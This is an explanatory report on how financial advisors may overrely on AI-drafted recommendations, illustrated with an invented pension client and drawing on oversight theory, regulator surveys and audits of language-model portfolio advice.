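# Advisor overreliance on AI recommendations and consumers' understanding of AI-driven financial advice

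## How AI enters financial advice, and what could go wrong

A financial advisor recommends financial products or plans to clients for pay. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, surveyed more than 4,100 advice firms in 2025 and found that 69% of their clients wanted help mainly with pensions. Advisors have long used software for projections and tax calculations. Software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write up a client's circumstances and draft the recommendation. Advisors may stop noticing when such a draft is poor or biased, and their clients may understand too little about the tools to notice either.

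### One recommendation from start to finish

Helen, an invented client, is 58, manages an office in Leeds and hopes to retire at 65. She has £180,000 in a pension she took out in the early 1990s, and she wonders whether to move it to a newer one with lower charges.

Her advisor begins by gathering facts. Helen describes her income, mortgage and plans, fills in a questionnaire about how much loss she could bear (about 80% of firms in the FCA survey use one), and hands over her old policy papers. An AI tool may transcribe the meeting and pull figures out of the papers. One of the papers, a badly scanned letter from 1993, shows that she has a guaranteed annuity rate, so the provider must turn her savings into a lifetime income on better terms than the market now offers. She loses this guarantee if she moves the money.

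The tool then drafts a report that compares charges, projects her savings to age 65, recommends a new pension and fluently explains why the move suits her. If the tool extracted nothing from the scanned letter, the draft recommends the transfer without mentioning the guarantee.

Next the advisor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. This check matters a great deal because usually no one else reviews the file. Firms told the FCA that they review around 30% of files for initial and replacement advice, and some review none for certain types of advice. Helen then decides what to do. She could ask why the report doesn't mention the guarantee, but only if she remembers that she has one and knows what it is worth.

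The report has to meet the requirement of *suitability*, which means that its recommendation must fit the client's goals, finances, knowledge and tolerance for risk. A recommendation that Helen put all her savings into shares a year before she needs the money would be unsuitable, as would one that she give up a valuable guarantee to save a little on charges.

### Who checks the output, and who answers for it

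Helen's advisor is using an *advisor-facing tool*, an AI system that drafts or ranks recommendations for an advisor, who decides what the client receives. The advisor checks the output, and the advisor's firm is responsible for it. Suppliers take care to leave that responsibility with advisors and their firms. For example, Altruist (2026), an American company that sells advisors an AI platform called Hazel, ends its announcement of a new planning feature by stating that neither Altruist nor Hazel provides financial advice.

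Helen could instead use a *robo-advisor*, an automated service that turns her answers into a portfolio and usually manages it. Nobody reviews her case individually before the money moves, though the firm that runs the service is responsible for how it works. Or she could ask a *general-purpose chatbot* such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was not built specifically to give financial advice. Helen would then be the only person checking the advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board requested, noted that these chatbots are outside the *regulatory perimeter*, the boundary between the activities a financial regulator supervises and those it does not. Few of the people who trust chatbots with money questions realise that the formal routes to redress will not apply.

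Mills also set out a five-level scale of autonomy, drawing on work by Feng and colleagues about AI agents. Each level is named after what the human still does.

| Level | Human's role | Example in financial services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An advisor has the AI summarise a client's details or draft a suitability letter |
| 2 | Collaborator | A customer and a chatbot build a savings plan together, step by step |
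| 3 | Consultant | The AI compares products across the market and recommends one; the advisor directs and signs off |
| 4 | Approver | An AI agent switches savings accounts; the customer authorises each step |
| 5 | Observer | An agent moves balances and pays bills within set limits; the customer monitors |

At level 3, "consultant" refers to the human, who gives guidance while the AI makes the recommendation. Helen's report is hard to place on the scale. Mills puts the drafting of suitability letters at level 1, which seems right if the advisor has already chosen the pension and wants the choice written up. If the tool also picks the pension, the draft belongs at level 3, even if the advisor thinks of the tool as a typing aid. Mills expects risks of "over-reliance or weak challenge" to appear at levels 2 and 3.

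### Tools in use, and how many firms have them

Altruist added its planning agent to Hazel in September 2026. The agent uses a client's financial documents, meeting notes and messages to produce a plan covering retirement, investments, cash flow, estate, tax and insurance. Altruist says this takes minutes, whereas advisors used to spend hours on each part. Dedicated calculation programs produce every figure, so the language model does no arithmetic. This is a sensible guard against arithmetic errors, but it would not help Helen, whose problem is that the calculation was missing a fact.

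In the UK, Aveni sells a tool called Assist, which joins the advisor's video call with the client and helps write the suitability report within minutes of the call ending. BlackRock's *Aladdin Wealth Launches AI-Enabled Commentary Tool for Wealth Advisors* (2025) describes a more limited product, Auto Commentary, which leaves recommendations to the advisor. Morgan Stanley was the first to adopt the tool, which combines risk data, the firm's own market outlook and the client's holdings into a narrative that the advisor can discuss with the client.

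Financial advisors have adopted AI quickly. The share of UK advice firms using AI rose from 29% to 60% in a year, and reached 88% among firms managing over £1bn, according to research by the consultancy the lang cat, reported in *AI use more than doubles among advice firms* (Abdi, 2026). In the United States, *Advisor AI use hits 80%, but client time still falls short* (Almazora, 2026) cites a Morningstar survey in which 80% of advisors used AI.

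These totals include AI used for note-taking as well as for advice. In *Advisors want more client time. Is AI actually giving it to them?*, Williams (2026) reported on a survey by Vanguard and Escalent in which advisors still used AI mostly for administrative tasks such as meeting notes. In Fidelity Adviser Solutions' *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026), 40% of UK advisors said their firm was using or implementing AI for suitability assessment and reporting, up from 11% in 2025. This figure is the closest to Helen's case, but it combines judging what suits a client with writing the judgment up, so the share of firms where AI shapes the recommendation itself is probably lower.

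Fidelity Adviser Solutions found that 24% of advisors at firms with five or fewer advisors used AI, against 62% at larger firms. Small firms may be adopting AI faster than they planned, since only 14% of them told the FCA in 2025 that they would use it in their advice process (though the FCA counted firms and Fidelity counted advisors). Internal rules have not kept up with adoption. Baxter, in *Providers have 'clear role' to help advice firms with AI governance support*, cited a NextWealth survey of 200 UK advice professionals in which fewer than 5% of advisors had a full AI policy with guidelines and sign-off.

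### Poor advice and biased advice

Poor advice is advice that is wrong for the particular client. Helen's transfer is poor advice, which anyone can tell from her file alone by reading the 1993 letter.

Biased advice leans in the same direction across many clients. Suppose three funds would suit Helen about equally well, and the tool picks the one that her advisor's firm runs. It costs a quarter of a percentage point more, or £450 a year on her £180,000. A reasonable advisor could defend that choice, but the tool makes it too often. The cause may be a *conflict of interest*, where whoever gives or supplies the advice gains if the client chooses one option over another. The bias may also come from the data behind the model, without anyone intending it.

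Rough arithmetic shows why Helen's advisor would struggle to notice a tilt towards the firm's own fund. The typical UK advisor has 150 clients, according to the FCA. If three funds, including the firm's own, suited all of them equally, a neutral tool would pick the firm's fund about 50 times, and chance would typically move that number by about six either way. A tool that picked it for 40% of clients would reach about 60, which could still be chance. Across 5,000 clients, the same tilt gives 2,000 picks where a neutral tool would make about 1,667, and chance typically accounts for a difference of only about 33. The firm, the tool's supplier or a regulator could therefore detect a tilt that an advisor reviewing one careful, plausible draft at a time could not.

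A shared input can do the same. Auto Commentary uses one firm's market outlook in the narratives for all its clients, so if the outlook were too favourable to American shares, many conversations would be too.

### Three claims

The concern about advisors and AI is that advisors accept flawed recommendations, that over time they lose the ability to spot them, and that clients' limited understanding makes the harm worse. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

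*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong AI recommendation that the person could have been expected to reject. Helen's advisor is overrelying on the AI if the letter is in her file and the advisor signs the transfer anyway, but not if the letter never reached the office, even though the advice is just as bad. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour automated output and discount information that contradicts it. For example, the advisor might read the letter but assume that the software must have already accounted for it.

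Much of the alarm comes from people who follow the banking industry. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school argued that people find it harder to review AI output as the tools improve: "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error." Leigh Coney, a consultant, added that experts judge work partly by its appearance, so they pass a draft without deeper analysis when it has the structure and professional tone they expect. When the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety arrangements, the most common answer was automation bias, chosen by 34%.

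Coney (2026), in *Why AI complacency is wealth management's most expensive bad habit*, warned financial advisors about complacency with AI. The usual response to this risk is *human oversight*, meaning that a person can review, change or stop what an AI system recommends or does. Schwab (2026), in *4 questions to help advisors avoid AI tools with risky embedded flaws*, called "human in the loop" an increasingly vague catchphrase that AI providers use as a safety net. Mills largely agrees and wants firms to specify what the reviewer should do, what information they get and when they can step in.

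Opinion pieces and a poll about people's worries cannot establish how often any of this happens. Measuring that requires the *catch rate*, the share of flawed recommendations that an advisor or client notices and stops. Raising this rate takes time. Hall imagined an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and leaves a person eleven hours of checking. A financial plan drafted in minutes poses the same problem.

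Advisors can also rely on AI too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject or discount an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. An advisor who once found a tax error in the tool's output might ignore its correct warning about high charges. In the Fidelity Adviser Solutions survey, lack of trust in AI output was the barrier to greater use that advisors cited most often (31%).

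The claim about fading ability concerns *deskilling*, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work that would exercise it. A trainee who has only ever edited AI drafts may be unable to compare two pensions unaided. *AI is automating the work that used to train new advisors* (Greenberg, 2026) describes how firms are handing over to AI the data gathering, analysis and report assembly on which juniors used to learn. Joseph Conroy, who runs a practice in Maryland, has his trainees do these tasks by hand until they master them. Chris McMahon, another founder, gave an example of what trainees might otherwise miss. A client says that a surviving spouse would need $50,000 a year, and the AI builds a plan on that number. An experienced advisor asks about the couple's travel spending, and the figure rises to $100,000.

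Devon Klumb of the investment platform Betterment took a milder view in the same article. Software took over tax projections and loan tables decades ago, and Klumb thinks new advisors can skip entering the inputs as long as they still know what the inputs are and question the results. Klumb worries about the loss of the familiarity with the numbers that used to come from typing them in.

All of this is about beginners. *The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay on a CFA Institute blog for investment professionals, argues more broadly that people who passively consume AI output lose judgment they already had. The essay is one author's opinion and relies largely on research from outside investment management.

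In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, finance professor Pawan Jain describes financial advice as a *credence good*, meaning that clients often cannot judge its quality even after buying it. A tax mistake, for instance, may stay hidden until an audit. In Jain's example, a chatbot tells a retired 63-year-old woman when to claim her state pension but overlooks her spouse's poor health, which could reverse the answer, and she may never find out. Jain thinks algorithm aversion and excessive trust have the same root, because people abandon a tool if they can see its mistakes but otherwise keep using it.

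Jain was writing about people who use a chatbot alone, so the argument applies somewhat differently to Helen. A trained person reads the software's output before it reaches her, but that may also make her less careful. Almazora (2026), in *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers*, reported that people who already pay for advice were the most likely to act on a chatbot's answers without checking them, though the study came from Evergreen.ai, which sells an AI advice app.

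### The case for the tools

Many in the field expect AI to do more good than harm, first because it could give more people access to advice. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, as Mills pointed out, so for most people the alternative to an AI-assisted recommendation is no recommendation. InvestmentNews' *How is AI rewiring financial planning?* reported on a global survey of financial planners in which 60% thought AI could improve access for underserved communities and the same share thought it would raise the quality of advice.

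AI may also correct people's mistakes. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* reports that Andrew Lo, Jillian Ross and a colleague at MIT built a chatbot to challenge users' mistaken beliefs about money, and that it produced a significant and lasting shift away from those beliefs. An off-the-shelf model had much less effect, which weakens the argument because most people have off-the-shelf models.

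Human advisors make errors too, and some earn more from one product than from another. An AI tool could check every file for a forgotten guarantee, whereas firms now review fewer than a third of files. Among large firms, 37% told the FCA that they would use AI in compliance work. An AI tool could also rank products without regard to the advisor's commission, but that helps only if the tool's supplier has no conflict of interest of its own.

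This case and the three claims are surprisingly compatible. The share of clients who receive flawed advice from an AI draft is roughly the share of drafts with a flaw, multiplied by the share of those flaws that the advisor misses. If, to use invented numbers, 5% of drafts are flawed and the advisor catches half of the flaws, 2.5% of clients receive flawed advice, compared with 4% for an advisor working without AI. If 8% of drafts are flawed and an inattentive advisor catches only a quarter of the flaws, 6% of clients receive flawed advice, which is worse than the advisor would have done alone.

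## What theory predicts about advisors who check AI and clients who cannot

An advisor's catch rate could fall from a half to a quarter for several reasons. The advisor's attention may drift, or careful checking may no longer seem worth the time. The advisor may notice something odd but decide it is too minor to act on, or may gain from leaving the recommendation unchanged. Psychologists and economists have theories about all of these, though only the theory about advisors gaining from a recommendation came from research on financial advice.

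### Attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people who supervise automated systems, usually while doing other work. Researchers had mostly treated automation bias separately from *complacency*, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend on how people divide their attention.

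Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Suppose Helen's advisor has four draft reports to sign before lunch and a client in the waiting room. The client needs attention now and the drafts already look finished, so the advisor skims them. Most of them are fine, which makes skimming seem safe, and the advisor looks a little less closely the next time. When Helen's draft arrives, the advisor might have the 1993 letter open on the screen and still not take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it, so years of experience may not protect an advisor.

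Patrick Hall gives a slightly different explanation in American Banker. He thinks reviewers who never find anything wrong get bored and tune out, which could happen even to someone with only one task. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving advisors only a stack of drafts to review. Catch rates should recover if competing tasks are the problem, but stay low if boredom is. If advisors caught as many planted flaws on their busiest days as on quiet ones, competing tasks could not be the explanation.

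An experiment on doctors suggests that inattention only partly explains why people miss an AI's errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system was 96% accurate and then made it steadily worse. It classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, then 60%, 50% and finally none. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, 58% was also the share of its errors that the physicians caught in that set.

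Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. These first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the physicians were evidently still listening to the recordings. But after seeing the AI's answers, they changed enough right answers to wrong ones that they got only 52% of the last ten recordings right, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. The last recordings also had mismatched sound and pictures, which may have confused people, and interpreting heart sounds is very different from giving financial advice. Still, the result fits poorly with a theory in which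 people miss errors because they aren't looking for them.

### Effort

Advisors may also check less because they have concluded that checking is rarely worth the effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm in which a human and an AI both look for the best option. The human finds it with probability *e*, and can raise *e* by working harder, at a cost *g(e)*. The AI finds it with probability *E* at no extra cost.

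Suppose the human has the final decision. A human who finds the answer gets a benefit *b*. If only the AI finds it, the human accepts the AI's recommendation and gets *βb*, where *β* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the AI's choice suits the human. The human's payoff is therefore:

*eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)*

The human works harder until the gain from a little more effort equals its cost, which happens when:

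*(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e)*

A better AI means a higher *E*, which shrinks the left side. The human then makes less effort, because finding the answer is worth less if the AI would probably have supplied it.

This loss of effort can outweigh the gain from a better tool. If *b* = 1, the cost of effort is *e*²/2, and the human, the firm and the AI agree completely about which option is best, then effort is 1 − *E*. Without an AI, the human always finds the answer. With an AI that finds it half the time, the human also finds it half the time, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 75%. With an AI that finds it 90% of the time, the chance is 91%. The human is perfect without AI only because of the simple cost formula, but real firms that buy a mediocre tool could see a milder dip. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might sometimes do better with a less reliable AI than the best it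 could get, because people would keep working. They also show that people make at least as much effort when they have the final decision as when the AI has it, which favours leaving the decision with the advisor.

In this model, effort means searching for an answer, whereas Helen's advisor has to check one. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school studied checking. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes their "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a firm must pay sharply more to keep people vigilant as the AI becomes more reliable.

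An example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a proper review takes half an hour of the advisor's time, worth £50, and always finds a flaw if there is one. If one draft in 20 has a flaw, the advisor spends £1,000 on reviews for each flaw found, so reviewing is worthwhile only if finding a flaw is worth at least that much to the advisor. If one draft in 200 has a flaw, the figure rises to £10,000. A penalty for missed flaws could replace the reward, but it works only for flaws that come to light. If only a tenth of them do, the penalty must be ten times as large as it would be if they all did. An advisor therefore has less reason to look for bad advice when clients rarely discover it.

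Advisors' beliefs about an AI tool matter as much as its quality. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI's capability and base their effort on that misjudgment, so a better AI does not necessarily improve the joint result. An advisor who hears that a new version is nearly perfect may stop checking its recommendations even if it is far less accurate than that.

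The effort theory has some experimental support. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own judgment. A tool can therefore reduce people's effort even when they underuse it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction on recruiters.

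The theory would be in serious doubt if a firm upgraded its tool, told its advisors how much better it was, and found that they spent just as long on each file. Paying advisors a bonus for each planted flaw they catch would also help show whether they miss flaws to save effort or because their attention lapses despite good intentions. The bonus should raise the catch rate considerably in the first case, but much less in the second.

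### Detection

Even a diligent advisor must decide when a doubt is serious enough to stop a draft. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing this decision with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments based on imperfect evidence. The theory distinguishes a person's *sensitivity*, or how well they can tell flawed output from sound output, from their *response bias*, or how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

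We can model each AI draft as arousing some suspicion in the advisor, who stops every draft that arouses more than a certain level. Flawed drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because a sound draft may contain something odd and a flawed one may read smoothly. An advisor with poor sensitivity, who has trouble telling flawed drafts from sound ones, needs better information or training. An advisor who sets the level too high could already catch more flaws, but needs a reason to act on smaller doubts.

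Rare flaws justify a higher level. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula for the best threshold. Put in terms of drafts, it is:

*threshold = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (stakes on a sound draft ÷ stakes on a flawed draft)*

The stakes on a sound draft are the value of passing it plus the loss from stopping it, and the stakes on a flawed draft are the value of catching it plus the loss from missing it. If the threshold ratio is 2, the advisor should stop a draft only when the evidence is at least twice as likely to appear in a flawed draft as in a sound one.

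Suppose the stakes are ten times as high on a flawed draft as on a sound one. If 5% of drafts have flaws, the threshold is 19 ÷ 10, or 1.9. If a better tool cuts the share of flawed drafts to 1%, the threshold rises to 9.9. The table shows the results if suspicion follows a bell curve in each group and averages 1.5 standard deviations higher for flawed drafts.

| Drafts with a flaw | Advisor's catch rate | Sound drafts stopped | Flawed drafts passed, per 1,000 drafts |
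|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 12% | 19 |
| 1% | 22% | 1% | 8 |

The advisor's catch rate falls by about two thirds, even though the advisor is as able and attentive as before. Yet fewer clients receive flawed advice, because the tool makes fewer mistakes. A falling catch rate therefore does not by itself show that a tool has made clients worse off, or even that the advisor is behaving unreasonably.

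*Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports the same caution. In its model of people taking AI advice, being generally ready to accept the advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. An advisor who accepts almost every recommendation from a very good tool may therefore be doing the right thing on average.

Whether the advisor's threshold is right for Helen depends on whose stakes go into the formula. If losing her guarantee would be 100 times as bad for her as a needless delay, then at a flaw rate of 1% she would want a threshold of about 1. The advisor would catch 78% of flawed drafts instead of 22%, but would also delay 23% of sound ones. An advisor who bears little of the loss and all the extra work has good reason to prefer the higher threshold.

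AI may affect both sensitivity and response bias. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that seeing a recommendation changes how much evidence people consider sufficient, whereas with hypothesis-driven tools, people's errors mostly reflect their own threshold. A tool that set out the evidence for and against transferring Helen's pension might therefore affect her advisor's judgment less than one that recommended the transfer.

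Sensitivity falls when flawed drafts look like sound ones. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four leading language models statistics that were too weak to show cause and effect. The models' responses included a warning about this at least 92% of the time when the request was academic, but only 7% to 18% of the time when it was for practical advice. The scenarios were about businesses adopting AI, but a financial draft without such warnings would also give the advisor fewer clues that something is wrong. A short request to reconsider the causal claims restored most of the warnings, so it may be a simple safeguard. Sensitivity may also decline over the years if advisors lose skill, as the theory of technology dominance predicts.

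Biased advice is even harder to detect. Langer and colleagues note that people can detect unfairness only after choosing a standard of fairness. For the tool that favors the firm's own fund, the standard might be equal treatment of equally suitable funds. Even then, an advisor who reviews one draft at a time has almost no sensitivity to the bias, however suspicious they are.

Researchers could test the claim about rare flaws by giving the same advisors some batches in which 20% of drafts contain planted flaws and others in which 1% do. The theory predicts that when flaws are rarer, advisors will stop a smaller share of both flawed and sound drafts. If neither share changed, the claim would be wrong. If advisors missed a larger share of the flawed drafts but stopped the same share of sound ones, they would have become worse at telling the two apart, perhaps through inattention.

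Counting only the flaws that advisors catch is not enough, because an advisor who stopped every draft would score 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and penalising people who change the true statements. Planting the flaws also avoids a problem that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) raise in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, which is that in real cases it can be difficult or impossible to establish what the unbiased decision would have been.

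### Conflicts that clients do not suspect

Commissions can give an advisor a reason to let a flawed recommendation through, which the discussion so far has left out. Economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani, in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), modelled advisors who earn commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. Clients who are wary of the commission consider it when deciding how much to trust the advice and pay for the product, which limits what the seller can gain from biased advice. Clients who naively believe that the advice is impartial do not impose this limit, so sellers can use high prices and high commissions to exploit them.

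In an example with invented numbers, Helen's advisor's firm keeps all of the extra £450 a year that the fund costs her. The firm also earns £1,500 a year from her in other fees, which it loses if she leaves. If she is wary, there is a 40% chance that she will spot the extra charge and leave. This costs the firm an average of £600 a year in other fees, more than the £450 it gains by recommending the fund. If she suspects nothing, the chance is 5% and the average cost is only about £100, even counting the lost £450. The firm could then raise the charge further before it had to worry about losing her.

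In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a commission can encourage advisors with wary clients to find out which product suits each person, so a ban might leave advisors less well informed. The model instead supports making commissions visible to naive clients.

An AI tool can hide a conflict of interest from the advisor too. If the tool's supplier earns money when advisors recommend certain funds, an advisor who doesn't know this can sincerely tell Helen that the advice is impartial. The supplier then has the seller's role, with the advisor as the unsuspecting client.

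In the model by Athey and colleagues, people make less effort when the AI's choice suits them, because they lose less by accepting it. This suggests that advisors have less reason to check a tool's recommendations when it favours products that pay them well. The model also includes the reverse case, in which a firm might use an "antagonistic" AI, whose mistakes are particularly unpleasant for the human, to keep people alert. Advisors would presumably check a tool more carefully if it kept recommending the products that earned them least.

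Inderst and Ottaviani's explanation predicts that trusting clients receive more slanted advice than wary ones. Researchers could test this by sending trained actors with identical finances to advisors and having some of the actors ask about commissions. If advisors recommended expensive funds to both groups equally often, clients' suspicion would not be restraining the advisors, and this part of the concern would be much weaker.

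### How much harm gets past both checks

All these mechanisms affect either the advisor's catch rate or the client's. The number of flawed recommendations that clients act on is:

*flawed recommendations × (1 − advisor's catch rate) × (1 − client's catch rate)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI tool drafts 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are flawed. If advisors catch 60% of the flawed recommendations and clients catch 10% of those the advisors miss, 50 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18 go uncaught. If the advisors' catch rate falls to 20% and the clients' to 5%, 50 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 38 go uncaught.

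In this example, the fall in the advisors' catch rate accounts for nearly all of the increase in flawed recommendations that get through. That fall alone would raise the number from 18 to 36. The fall in the clients' catch rate alone would raise it only to 19, because clients caught few flawed recommendations to begin with. The two effects multiply, but this adds just one further case, for a total of 38.

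Even that 10% may overstate clients' ability to catch bad advice. Clients who cannot tell good advice from bad might still turn down one recommendation in ten because they are busy or nervous. They would stop 10% of the flawed recommendations and 10% of the sound ones. Making them more suspicious would raise both figures, so only better understanding or better information would improve their choices.

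The formula can also underestimate how many flaws get through, because some flaws are harder to spot than others. Suppose 25 of the 50 flaws are obvious and 25 are subtle. Advisors catch all the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, while clients could catch 20% of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The average catch rates are still 60% and 10%, but 20 flaws get through instead of 18, because the advisors have already caught every flaw the clients could catch.

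Clients can be more useful if they know things their advisors don't. Helen may remember the guarantee even if the scanned letter is illegible, and only the couple in McMahon's example knew how much they spent on travel. Suppose that 25 flaws are visible in the file and another 25 concern the client's life. Advisors catch all the flaws in the file and 20% of those about the client's life, while clients catch none in the file and 20% of those about their lives. Advisors again catch 60% of all flaws and clients 10%, but only 16 flaws get through. Knowing which personal facts a recommendation depends on may help a client more than knowing how the AI works.

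### When one check weakens the other

The weaknesses reinforce each other only if a change in one person's checking changes the other's. Multiplying the two catch rates does not show that this happens.

The most obvious risk of advisor review is that clients check a report less carefully because a professional has signed it. Suppose Helen would catch 20% of flawed recommendations if they came straight from the tool, but only 5% once her advisor has approved them. If the tool produced 50 flawed recommendations for clients like her, 40 would get through without an advisor, and 19 would get through with an advisor who catches 60%. The advisor still helps a great deal, even though Helen is less careful. Clients would be worse off than with no review only if the advisor caught fewer than about 16% of the flaws.

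Clients can also influence how carefully advisors check. An advisor whose clients ask awkward questions is more likely to be held responsible for a missed flaw, and so has more reason to check carefully. Suppose that clients' catch rate falls from 10% to 5% and that advisors respond by checking less, so that their own rate falls from 60% to 50%. The number of flaws that get through rises from 18 to about 24, compared with 19 if the advisors had not reacted. Clients' understanding would then matter much more than their own low catch rate suggests.

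Both effects are easy to test in principle. Researchers could show clients identical flawed recommendations and tell a random half that an advisor had approved them. If both halves caught the same share of the flaws, the advisor's approval would not be making clients less careful. Researchers could also tell a random half of advisors that the client will go through the report line by line with an accountant. If those advisors caught no more planted flaws than the rest, clients' scrutiny would not be keeping advisors careful.

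## Tests of the tools: what poor and biased AI advice looks like

To measure an advisor's catch rate, researchers first need to know what flaws AI recommendations contain. They find out through audits, in which they ask a model to advise many invented clients and compare its answers with a benchmark. No advisor reads the answers, so an audit can estimate how often recommendations are flawed but not how often anyone would notice. The main audits also tested general-purpose models, whereas tools built for advisors, such as Hazel, add their own data and calculations.

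The table gives examples of flaws from Helen's report, starting with the easiest to spot.

| Flaw | Example in Helen's report | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | It gives the wrong charge for the new pension | Looking up the charge |
| Missing client fact | It leaves out her guaranteed annuity rate | Comparing the draft with her file |
| Excess cost | It recommends a fund that costs more than an equivalent one | Pricing funds that the draft doesn't mention |
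| Tilt across clients | It puts slightly less in shares than it would for a man with the same finances | Comparing drafts for many clients |

### Facts that are wrong, missing or ignored

Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, lists hallucination (confident but false model output) among the major hurdles for AI financial advice. An advisor who looks up a hallucinated charge or tax limit can catch the error. A missing fact is harder to catch because the draft gives no sign of where to look.

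A draft that mentions a fact without using it is even harder to notice. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, looked for this problem in GPT-4o and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4. They invented 1,000 clients whose ages, incomes, savings and debts varied almost independently. Each model divided every client's money among the same 20 products and explained its choices. Ross and Lo then fitted a simple statistical model to predict these allocations from the clients' characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

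For the amount in shares, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55% with the full-sized GPT-5.4. Ross and Lo also calculated an overall score for how much an allocation depends on a few characteristics:

*concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²*

The score is the sum of *s*² over all characteristics, where *s* is the fraction of the predictive weight that one characteristic carries. It is 1 if a single characteristic carries all the weight, and 1/*k* if *k* characteristics carry equal weight. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares. Risk tolerance accounts for almost all of that, because its *s* is 0.88 and 0.88² is about 0.77.

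Suppose Helen ticks "aggressive" on her questionnaire. A model that relies mostly on this answer would put much of her £180,000 into shares, as it would for a 30-year-old who ticked the same box, even though she wants to retire in seven years. Suitability depends on her capacity to bear a loss as well as her willingness to risk one. The draft could still look closely tailored to her if it discussed her age and retirement date fluently.

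Ross and Lo argue that spot checks of individual outputs cannot detect this flaw. That is true if the advisor only reads the draft, but the advisor could also ask the tool to redo it as if Helen were retiring at 60. If the amount in shares barely changed, her retirement date would have little effect on the tool's advice.

The audit doesn't show that any particular allocation was wrong, and Ross and Lo say reasonable advisors would disagree about the right allocation. They also tested only one company's models and had no human advisors for comparison. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is large, so the 88% figure is a poor guide to newer tools.

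Web search helped the models unevenly. With GPT-4o, the weight on risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% for cash and savings, but only from 88% to 81% for shares. The GPT-5.4 models produced better diversified portfolios after searching, but the portfolios also varied less between clients. GPT-4o's explanations often got worse. One switched to "safety and low-risk" for a client with an aggressive risk profile, a contradiction an advisor could spot without checking anything else.

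### Cost and concentration

In *Biased echoes* (2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how an investor aged 15, 30 or 50, willing to take little, some or a lot of risk, should invest $10,000. They asked each model about each combination of age and risk level ten times and compared the resulting 270 portfolios with a low-cost fund that tracks stock markets worldwide. They then repeated the test on ChatGPT with a warning to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management (paying someone to pick investments in the hope of beating the market).

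| Risk | Models' portfolios | Benchmark fund | ChatGPT after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much in one country | Over 93% in US shares | 59% | About 80% |
| Too much in a few industries | Extra weight in technology and consumer goods | Spread more widely | Better, but still above the benchmark |
| Trend chasing | Up to 28% in the three most traded shares | 9% | About the same as the benchmark |
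| Active investment | Over 51% in active funds or individual shares | None | Much lower |
| Annual charges | Higher than the benchmark | 0.07% | Lower, but still above the benchmark |

A narrower request, saying only that the investor didn't want to pay management fees, had much less effect. Charges did not fall significantly, and ChatGPT still put over 48% of the money into active funds or individual shares. Asking for socially responsible investments increased both active investment and charges. An advisor who adds one client preference to a prompt may therefore make the draft worse in ways unrelated to that preference.

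Someone who looks up what the funds hold and charge can see most of these flaws in a single portfolio. Waiting for poor results would not have revealed the flaws in the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios. Over the 18 months from July 2023, those portfolios earned about as much for the risk they took as the benchmark did, probably because technology shares rose so strongly. The Copilot portfolios did significantly worse.

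Winder and colleagues treat any departure from the world index as a risk, which is debatable. Their prompt gave no country or retirement date, and many competent advisors would give an American client more than 59% in American shares. The evidence on charges is more convincing, since few clients have a reason to pay more for similar investments.

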